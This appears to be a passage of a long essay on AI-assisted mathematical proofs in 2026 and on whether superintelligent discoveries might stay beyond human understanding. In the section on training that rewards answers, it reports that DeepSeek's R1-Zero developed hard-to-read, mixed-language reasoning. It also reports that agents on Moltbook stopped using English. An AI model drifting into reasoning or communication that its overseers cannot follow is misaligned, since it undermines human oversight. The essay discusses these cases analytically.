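Holtz's six-page note explains why the ceiling implies the hypothesis, but it does not prove that the total stays below the ceiling. That step is the hardest part of the argument, and it still depends on the Lean proof with its long chain of theta lifts. Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, so AI contributed to the explanation as well as the discovery.

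At the start of December, specialists could describe the strategy of the Riemann hypothesis proof and follow some of its steps in detail, but Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This describes two weeks of work, and mathematicians often need months to absorb even a conventional proof of this importance. Such fast progress makes it unlikely that the whole argument is beyond human understanding, though the remaining part could be much harder to explain.

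### Masullo's unfinished proof

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another attempt at the same problem appeared. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician living in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His 940-page draft aims to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof does. He had expected to spend another year on it with his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, and said it was not ready for submission. Conrad explained that saying nothing would have strengthened the belief that human creativity needs AI.

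Conrad at first described the proof as credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The draft was still incomplete at the end of November.

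Masullo can explain the ideas behind his draft, which no one can yet do for Alpöge's library, but nobody can yet say that those ideas prove the hypothesis. If he can repair the draft, mathematicians will have a second proof of the theorem, devised by a person who understood each part as he wrote it. That would explain the result even if Alpöge's proof remained hard to follow.

### OpenAI's results on fluids and prime numbers

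Some AI proofs are short enough to read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof is 166 pages long, so a specialist can work through it. Much of the argument that followed was about who deserved credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related papers the same day, and in November they announced a stronger solution.

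On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an internal model. One concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the full hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of some fixed boundary less than 1. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a strip that narrowed with height. OpenAI's manuscript put the boundary at 7/8, and another, using a different method, put it at 11/12. In counting the primes up to 10¹⁶, a zero at 7/8 could cause an error of around 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis keeps errors near 10⁸. Even so, Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that the number theorist Alex Kontorovich said a human who proved this would receive an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

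Specialists could assess these manuscripts by reading them, as usual. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that people had edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability, and that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed it was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. The manuscript used techniques Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł, so part of the argument was already familiar to both mathematicians.

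Others used the result before they had checked it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the boundary at 7/8 and derives a new bound from it. The paper says it did not examine the proof or its formal version, and its theorem is worded to hold even if OpenAI's claim is wrong. This caution was reasonable, since three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

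According to a second-hand report, Radziwiłł reduced a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann result to half a page. If so, the long proof obscured a simple idea, but a second-hand report is too little evidence to rely on. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a different argument, using complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both fractions, but it reaches only a much weaker boundary, at 599/600.

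An earlier discovery is better evidence that AI results can have simpler explanations. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic says that the result was a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself, and that Alpöge and Furman examined Claude's work to see how it related to earlier research. By November, Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, had found a new proof based on papers by Enrico Bombieri, Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined their methods when the papers were written, 26 years before Claude. People had apparently had the necessary concepts for decades but had not combined them.

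### Whether people must understand a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a derivation nobody can understand is not a proof in the full sense. They say proof is special because, although people have to take someone's word in most matters, a mathematician can in principle check a proof alone, so it has to be intelligible and contain ideas that people can share.

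Ordinary proofs produce surprising certainty, given how many gaps and small mistakes they contain. De Toffoli and Duede describe the standard explanation, which is that mathematicians could in principle expand any good proof into a formal one with every step explicit. On this view, an ordinary proof is a convenient approximation of the formal ideal. They think the large number of AI formalisations should lead mathematicians to reconsider this view. A formal proof that gives people no insight lacks something that informal proofs provided, and they propose to define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people understanding.

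They are right that the kind of trust changes. A mathematician who accepts Alpöge's result because several programs accepted it relies on those programs and the people who wrote them. Running the checker personally does not change this, because the mathematician still has not seen why the result is true. Conrad objected to the release on related grounds, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand.

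But mathematicians have never checked everything for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians trust one another when they borrow tools from fields outside their own. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, is spread over hundreds of articles, and hardly anyone has read them all. Human referees also miss errors that Lean would catch. The checked library is better evidence for the truth of the Riemann hypothesis than many human-written proofs of similar difficulty were for their own theorems in the first week after release.

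Mathematicians can also use a computer-checked proof for some purposes without understanding it. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis only require it to be true, and Yates says that the new proof confirms an enormous amount of this work. Someone who uses one of these theorems does not need to know anything about theta lifts.

Mathematicians who accept the proof generally do not think the work is finished. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Maynard was delighted to see the hypothesis settled, but IBTimes Australia reports that he found a proof by AI "slightly unsatisfying". The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and expected that understanding it would take time. His institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Techno-Science's *An AI solves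 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study similarly described OpenAI's October release as the beginning of human understanding rather than its completion.

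So the two sides disagree more about the word "proof" than about mathematics. Both want people to understand the ideas in the code, but De Toffoli and Duede wouldn't call it a proof until people do, while their opponents would call it one now and keep working. De Toffoli and Duede's charge that the triumph is empty is harder to defend, because mathematicians have already started to get ideas out of the code, including Rubinstein's 15 steps and Holtz's criterion.

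Those ideas are useful when somebody changes the problem, because knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true does not show whether the same method works for other functions. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check found that the new code compiles, but it relies on three theorems from the literature that Axiom Math assumed without formalising. Someone has to read those theorems, understand them and confirm that the code states them correctly.

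This kind of work takes up the time of busy people. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and dozens of specialists put aside other work to study its proof. The manuscripts OpenAI released in October contain hundreds of other results, most of which will attract far fewer readers. Some may remain unexplained for years because no one has taken the time to explain them.

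## How a superintelligence differs from a narrow system, and why its findings might be harder to follow

The AI models behind the mathematical results of 2026 are much more general than AlphaFold or a chess engine, since the same model can write a proof, a computer program or a letter. Whether that brings them close to superintelligence depends on what the word means.

### Definitions of superintelligence

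The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence might take:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
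- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or system across many fields.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compared the difference to the one between humans and chimpanzees.

A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, only faster, so people could in principle retrace its work if they had enough time. The comparison with chimpanzees is more worrying, because a chimpanzee could not follow a lecture on prime numbers however much time it had.

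Google DeepMind researchers made the idea of breadth more precise. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. Their ratings, from September 2023, include these examples:

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
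|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

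AlphaFold is at the top of the narrow column because it predicts protein structures better than the best scientists. A general system is placed at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and one at level 5 would be a superintelligence. The general column is now out of date. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 review of such schemes, also notes a criticism of having only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) prefer five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which suits systems broader than AlphaFold but narrower than a person.

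A system slightly better than the best human at most tasks would be superintelligent by Morris and colleagues' definition but not by Bostrom's, which requires a large margin. The size of the margin affects how well humans could understand the system's findings. Today's best mathematician could probably follow the work of someone slightly better.

Morris and colleagues add that a superintelligence might have skills with no human counterpart, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. But people could still understand some results that they couldn't have produced themselves, such as a translation of whale calls.

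Other researchers think that comparing machines with people is a mistake. The test that Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, propose, from a group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, measures how well a system finds a short rule behind some data and uses it to predict what comes next. Suppose the data are the digits 010101 and so on, a hundred digits long. A system that answers "repeat 01" has found a rule, which also predicts the next digit. One that copies out all hundred digits has found nothing. In the version with strings of 0s and 1s, the score is

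φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that give a real rule, ρ₂ the share that only list where the 1s fall, and ρ₃ the share that copy the sequence. Each δ measures how much those answers compress the data. The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, got every sequence right but only by listing positions, so its score was 0.419/10, or about 0.042 out of 1. The models tested are now old, and the only perfect score belongs to the team's own method, which achieves it by design.

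People can have a short rule without understanding it. The formula for clumps of dark matter is short, and physicists still cannot say why it holds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are therefore too generous about human understanding when they treat a compressed sequence as a comprehended one. Their definition makes superintelligence sound easier to follow because a system that excelled at this test would produce short rules, but people might still not understand them.

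### How general AI systems are in late 2026

AI systems are now strongest in mathematics and code. By early September, OpenAI's model Astra had produced results in geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, cryptography and combinatorics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A version of Claude contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

The other abilities of AI systems are less well understood. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults on all ten, because a system may be far above most people on one and below them on another. But they found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and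 metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would only do at least as well as almost anyone in an ordinary sample of adults, which is well short of superintelligence.

Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that such unevenness doesn't matter. On this view, AI combines roughly human skill at language and concepts with a computer's speed and memory, so it can do things no person can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes. The post compares AI's weak spots with those of humans, who are more intelligent than chimpanzees despite having worse working memory. It also suggests that AI may never greatly exceed people in taste or judgement. Such an AI would be superhuman in several important ways, but not in Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

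Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the Riemann proof shows that AI is about to exceed people generally. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he posted this view two days after the announcement. According to Business Today, Wang compared the proof with an earlier result, when OpenAI's o3 model mastered the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, in December 2024. He argued that the competition's hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business, but that AI couldn't yet do those jobs because it lacked knowledge and practical skills, which developers supplied over the next two years. Since the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, he expects AI to gain the knowledge and skills needed in those fields too. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific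 know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The newsletter leaves open which view is right.

The two sides disagree about whether difficulty can be measured on one scale. Wang's argument works only if a mind that can solve the hardest problem in mathematics already has most of what it needs in other fields. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt (quoted in Willison 2025) said the obstacles that still kept AI from doing high-quality research alone included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If developers have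 solved those problems, Wang may be right.

But some of these difficulties were never as severe in mathematics. A proof checker can show immediately whether an attempt has succeeded, while a biologist may wait months for an experiment. Alpöge also supplied some of the long-term planning when he steered Claude for almost six weeks. Most sciences also rely heavily on experiments. The researchers who disagree about metformin need results from living animals and patients, and a cleverer argument would not replace them. The proof is therefore strong evidence about reasoning where answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

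AI may not stay confined to mathematics, though. Understanding AI notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### What breadth changes

People chose both the question AlphaFold answers and the form of its answer, which is largely why biologists find its predictions easy to use. As Carter points out, scientists have dealt with opaque computer methods before, but they still decided which questions were worth studying.

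A general system could make both choices. Claude's August result about the zeta function is a small example. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that the result solved a problem nobody had set. Sutherland told Axios that AI could now do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

Suppose doctors asked a superintelligence how to treat a disease, without specifying what kind of answer they wanted. It might tell them to keep a combination of 200 blood measurements below a threshold. They could test this advice with an ordinary clinical trial, and it might work very well. But the combination would have no name and would not appear in any theory they knew. To understand why it worked, they would first have to work out what the combination measured, whereas biologists using AlphaFold already know what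 its predictions represent.

A general system could also connect fields that no one person has mastered. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. One such link led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Gerhard Frey observed that if the theorem were false, one could construct a particular kind of elliptic curve, and Wiles's work showed that no such curve exists. Marian Kechlibar, who studied number theory, says in a comment quoted by Noahpinion that such links are rare because mathematicians specialise in tiny subfields and have only a vague idea of the work in neighbouring ones.

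A connection between fields can be much harder to find than to learn. Once Frey had pointed out the connection, other mathematicians could learn it. If a discovery depends on five fields, five specialists can each check a part, as large scientific projects already do. Working out what happens when a condition changes is harder. If changing a drug's chemistry alters an immune response, which then changes the best way to run a trial, no specialist can work out the whole effect alone. The team might understand every part and still be slow to answer Woodward's questions.

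Breadth can also make a system's results easier to understand. Nobody can ask AlphaFold why it put a residue in a particular place, but a general system can answer questions, try another explanation and produce a simpler version of its work. Claude and ChatGPT both helped people explain the Riemann proof. If superintelligence includes superhuman skill at teaching, people should be able to learn more from it than from a narrow system that is equally strong in one field.

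Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page science fiction story in *Nature*, is set in a world where that teaching doesn't happen. In it, a journal editor looks back on 25 years without a submission of original research. Enhanced people called metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary people cannot receive. The journals get "second-hand accounts translated into human language". Human scientists interpret these accounts, take apart metahuman inventions and try to observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

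Chiang's scientists struggle to follow the metahumans because the metahumans are cleverer and no longer publish in a form that other people can read. A better translation would solve the second problem but perhaps not the first. People give at least four reasons to expect a superintelligence's findings to be similarly hard to follow, and a good translation would help more with some of these than with others.

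### Too many results, too quickly

The simplest reason a superintelligence's findings might be harder to follow is that people wouldn't have time to study them all. Carter mentions a short story by Steven Peck in which AI produces eight million research papers a day. If each reader got through eight papers a day, it would take a million full-time readers to look at each paper once. Carter worries that useful discoveries would be lost because no institution could sort through so many papers.

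Speed already makes a difference in laboratories. Noahpinion describes a project that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo, which lowered the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. It quotes the commentator Ole Lehmann, who says the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month. At 25 a month, one round would take that researcher 20 years. Tao sees similar possibilities in mathematics, where AI could try 20 techniques on each of a thousand problems, and most of those attempts would be too tedious for a person to bother with.

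However, none of this makes any single result harder to understand. A recipe for making a protein is no harder to read because it is cheaper. The mathematical results from applying standard techniques to neglected problems should be easier to follow than most, because the techniques are familiar. People would still have to choose what to study, and the same systems could help by sorting and summarising the results.

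The drawback is that people would understand a smaller share of what is known, which could be serious if the results depend on one another. If result 500 uses results 1 to 499, someone who wants to know why it holds may have to understand hundreds of earlier results first, and by then the system may have reached result 5,000. People would always be behind, even though they could understand each step.

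### More parts than a person can hold in mind

Psychologists estimate that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, often as few as four. A computer has no comparable limit, so it could detect patterns that depend on many variables at once.

Suppose 30 genes affect the risk of a disease, and each gene is either on or off. If every gene adds a fixed amount to the risk, the rule for calculating it needs 31 numbers, one for each gene and one for the starting risk. A doctor can understand this rule as a sum. At the other extreme, every combination of genes might have its own unrelated risk. The rule would then be a table of 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion. A machine could store the table and predict every patient's risk, but neither the machine nor the doctor would have a general explanation, because the table has no pattern.

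The cases in between are more troubling. The risk might follow a rule with 40 parts that all affect one another, which a superintelligence could consider as a whole but a person could only work through one part at a time. The person could confirm that each part was right and still be unable to guess what would happen if two of them changed. On de Regt's account, the rule would not be intelligible to that person, because they could not see its consequences without a long calculation.

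People get around this limit by writing things down, drawing diagrams and naming groups of ideas so that they can think of each group as one idea. A strong chess player sees a king safe behind its pawns as a single pattern, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Rubinstein's outline of the Riemann proof similarly replaces millions of lines of code with 15 steps.

Good theories also make findings easier to follow, because they tend to be shorter than what they replace. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and covers falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets, which people had previously described separately. If a superintelligence looks for the simplest account of its data, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think it should, that account may often have fewer parts for people to remember. This isn't guaranteed in any particular case, because a very capable system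 would probably use both simple regularities, such as planetary orbits, and irregular designs, such as the pieces of metal in radio chips.

### Training that rewards answers rather than clarity

Developers train AI systems towards whatever they measure, and correctness is often easier to measure than clarity. AlphaFold's training penalised errors in the predicted positions of atoms but did not reward the system for explaining its predictions.

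A language model's written reasoning can become hard to follow in the same way. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which it had trained by rewarding correct final answers in a required layout. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. A company racing its competitors might not accept even a slight reduction, especially if keeping the reasoning readable reduced performance more as the systems improved.

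Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, suspects that companies have little interest in clarity. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless.

But many people who use AI results want explanations. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Harris's colleague Andrew Blumberg imagines Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that says cancer can be cured. The sentence might be true, but people would want to learn something from it. An engineer repairing a machine needs to know how it works, and a doctor needs to know which patients a treatment might harm. Carter goes further and says that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed. Metformin is a counterexample if interpreting a discovery means explaining it.

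Developers can also get the answer first and the explanation later. Sernau's team, for example, used Claude to shorten Alpöge's proof after he had released it. A system trained only to be right can leave an untidy record of its work, but a second system, or the same one with different instructions, may be able to tidy it. It is unclear how often this would work for results much harder than today's.

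### Concepts that do not match ours

Carter's main concern is what he calls the legibility problem, the risk that knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. He separates this from the problem of seeing inside neural networks, because researchers who could read every step of a system's reasoning might still find concepts with no human equivalent. Carter thinks this is more likely in science than in chess, because a stronger scientist can change the ideas people use to describe the world, whereas the rules of chess are fixed.

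Carter also expects AI systems to develop their own ways of communicating. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, some agents stopped using English, though he concedes that what they wrote was closer to junk than to science. A private language is also less of an obstacle to human understanding than a new concept, since a message in an unfamiliar code may express an ordinary thought.

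Carter bases the claim about concepts on the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that science occasionally goes through revolutions that change what its basic terms mean. He called the theories before and after a revolution incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. One of his examples is mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics but can be converted into energy in Einstein's, so a sentence about mass may not mean the same thing in both.

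Kuhn's work does little to support the idea that people couldn't learn a machine's concepts. Physics students learn Newton's theory first and Einstein's later, and they can use either. Kuhn later compared the process to learning a second language, which a person can do even when some of its words have no exact translation. His examples are also all revolutions that people made and other people came to understand. If they apply to AI at all, they suggest that unfamiliar concepts take time and teaching to learn.

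Language models start out with human concepts because they learn from human writing, but they won't necessarily keep to them. AlphaGo first learned from human games and still played move 37. On the other hand, AlphaZero never saw a human game but arrived at many human chess concepts, perhaps because those concepts describe something real about chess. A superintelligence studying the same world as human scientists would presumably rediscover much of what they know, even if the rest of its ideas were strange.

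So far, AI has produced few concepts that look foreign to experts. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* compares systems like AlphaFold to an ever more detailed map, which gives people more of the same kind of information. When OpenAI announced Astra's mathematical results, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Scientific American reports that Maynard saw what seemed to be a "new real idea" in Claude's August result. Ye later reached the same result, however, by combining methods from older papers. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof may be more original, but mathematicians are still working through it.

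These examples come from systems well short of superintelligence, so they can't rule out stranger concepts later. Rapid discovery could also turn a temporary difficulty in understanding into a lasting one. Carter notes that past scientific revolutions took generations and suggests that AI could compress future ones into years or months. If a student needs five years to master a new set of concepts and a superintelligence replaces them every year, people could never catch up, even if they were capable of learning each set. They would also have to learn the newest concepts from the machine, because no human teacher would know them yet.

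## Whether some discoveries could stay beyond human understanding for good

A student who masters each new set of concepts but never catches up is short of time. Some philosophers think that people face a stricter limit, and that no person could understand certain truths even with endless time and a patient teacher. Their usual argument starts from the fact that human beings are animals:

1. The human mind evolved, like the mind of every other animal.
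2. Every other evolved mind lacks the concepts to grasp some truths.
3. The human mind therefore probably lacks some too.

This conclusion alone would not show that a superintelligence would make discoveries beyond human reach. The superintelligence would also have to understand one of the truths that people cannot, and be unable to teach it to them.

### The case for a permanent limit

The linguist Noam Chomsky likes to illustrate the argument with rats. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says that a rat can learn to run quite complicated mazes, but nobody will ever train one to run a maze where it must turn right at every prime number. The rat lacks the concept of a prime number and cannot acquire it. Chomsky asks why people should be different: "are we some kind of angels?"

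Chomsky also thinks abilities and limits come from the same source. People can run because of how their bodies are built, and the same build prevents them from flying. Likewise, the properties of the mind that allowed people to develop quantum theory may prevent them from developing some other theory. Chomsky therefore separates problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Heredity was a problem, because biologists explained it after discovering the structure of DNA. He suspects voluntary action is a mystery. Scientists know a good deal about how muscles and nerves lift a finger, but he says they have no idea how a person decides to lift it.

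In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's inborn structure limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out Fodor's reasoning. A brick has no mental structure and learns nothing, so anything that learns must start with some structure. That structure limits which beliefs the mind can hold. Fodor concludes that there must be some significant truths the mind cannot believe.

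In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp something that a monkey cannot. A property is still real when a mind is closed to it, just as electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them.

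McGinn calls closure relative if some other kind of mind could solve the problem and absolute if no possible mind could. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed to armadillos, because people can do it. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to make discoveries that people cannot understand must assume relative closure, with some truths closed to people but open to the machine.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

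Chomsky and Fodor argue that some truths are beyond human reach, but they do not prove that the answer to any particular question is one of them. McGinn goes further and claims that people will never understand how the brain produces conscious experience, although he is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it.

Through introspection, people are aware of pain or the look of yellow, but not of how either depends on the brain. McGinn thinks that studying the brain cannot reveal this property either, because people perceive things laid out in space, and no spatial property could make it clear why a piece of tissue feels anything. He concludes that scientists cannot reach the property by inferring things they cannot see, because explaining physical observations requires only more physical concepts. In his account, for example, they arrived at the concept of a molecule by thinking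 of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale.

The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim about spatial properties. He supports it by asking readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicting that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that this is an intuition rather than an argument. Such intuitions have been wrong before. John Locke thought people could never reach the true science of matter because their ideas of matter depend so heavily on the senses, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been mistaken.

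Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his example is a poor model for a superintelligence's discoveries. On his account, people cannot explain consciousness because of how they form concepts, and he says in a footnote that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped. A superintelligence that learned about brains by observing them would presumably fail too. Success would require a radically different mind, perhaps one that thought about brains as people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn leaves open whether any mind, including a machine, could solve the problem.

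### How good the comparison with animals is

The argument's second premise is true of rats and monkeys, but the conclusion follows only if people are like them in the relevant way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people are not. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it isn't baffled. People are baffled by consciousness because they understand the question well enough to know they lack an answer.

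The main difference between humans and rats here is that humans have language. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. A child who has learned division can learn what a prime is from that sentence. People can also write down what they have worked out, so the next generation doesn't have to start again. The rat's failure in the maze is therefore weak evidence about the limits of a mind that can learn concepts through language.

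McGinn's paper contains a possible reply. He describes the kind of mind David Hume thought people have, in which every idea is a copy of something the senses have presented. Such a mind could see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation because it couldn't form the concept of an atom. So a mind can understand a question without being able to understand the answer. McGinn says that human children are often in this position for a while. But the Humean mind is imaginary, and nobody has identified an actual creature that can ask a question yet could never be taught to understand the answer.

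Dennett's reply covers only the questions that people can ask, and a superintelligence might answer questions that no person could formulate. People would then be in the monkey's position and would not feel that anything was missing. The animal comparison supports this possibility better than it supports McGinn's claim about consciousness, but nobody can give an example to test it. Such answers would also matter less in practice, because people are unlikely to want a result if they cannot form any idea of what it is about, unless it has effects they can recognise, such as a cure.

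### Limits on thinking and limits on knowledge

Vlerick accepts that biology limits how people think. He denies that this puts any part of the world beyond their understanding, because minds can represent the same thing in different ways. For example, one creature might specify a point in space by two coordinates. Another might divide space into frames, divide the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and continue until it has located the point. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can locate the point as precisely as they like.

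The example refutes Fodor's claim that closure must follow from inborn structure. It doesn't show that people have access to everything, because Vlerick chose two equally powerful systems. A creature that could tell only left from right would also have its own way of representing position, but it would miss nearly everything about position. Vlerick agrees that some of the world may be beyond human understanding. He argues only that biological limits alone don't prove it.

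Vlerick also complains that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn consider the mind without its tools. McGinn remarked that people walk naturally, swim with effort and should not even attempt to fly, and Vlerick answers that they fly in aeroplanes. He thinks mathematics, writing, instruments and other people extend the mind in a similar way. For example, Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to develop a theory in which they are neither.

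Some of Vlerick's other examples are less convincing. A chemist can use litmus paper to identify an acid without tasting it, and a colour-blind man can learn which objects are red by asking his wife. Both learn a fact without being able to explain it. But a student of relativity can explain why a moving clock runs slow and calculate how much slower it would run at twice the speed. If a superintelligence worked like litmus paper, people could learn any number of facts from it without understanding why they were true. Tools count against a permanent limit on understanding only if they help people explain facts, as mathematics helped Einstein.

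### True theories that never feel right

Another objection to McGinn is that he confuses being unable to find a theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, call the first representational closure and the second psychological closure. Either can occur without the other. Astronomers once had a firm intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's false theory that the sun circles the earth. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two locations. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to predict what such particles do.

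Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn goes from bafflement to the conclusion that the true theory is out of reach. They quote a 1991 review in which Dennett made a related criticism, that anyone who wants to set limits on human thought should first look at the concepts scientists have recently developed. Feelings of absurdity are also a poor guide to what people can learn, since it once seemed absurd that organisms too small to see could kill a human being.

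The same distinction applies to gravity, one of Chomsky's mysteries. Isaac Newton explained the motion of the planets by a force that acts across empty space, though he himself found such a force absurd. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), Chomsky thinks that scientists then gave up hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories. But a physicist with Newton's theory can explain why there are tides and how they would change if the moon were twice as far away. That counts as understanding by Woodward's test, even if nobody can picture how the moon pulls on the sea.

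Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is less comforting if a machine finds the theory. Suppose a superintelligence handed over a true theory of some disease as a huge computer program. People would have an accurate representation of the disease and could use it to predict what happens to each patient, but they might be unable to say why any of the predictions held. That inability is exactly what people fear, even if merely lacking the feeling of understanding is harmless. Vlerick and Boudry do require more for understanding than a bare representation, namely a coherent network of representations that bears on the facts. But this leaves open whether a person has to hold the network in mind or whether it is enough for the network to be written down, even if nobody can follow it.

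### Deutsch's universal explainers

The strongest optimistic claim comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces part of the reply.

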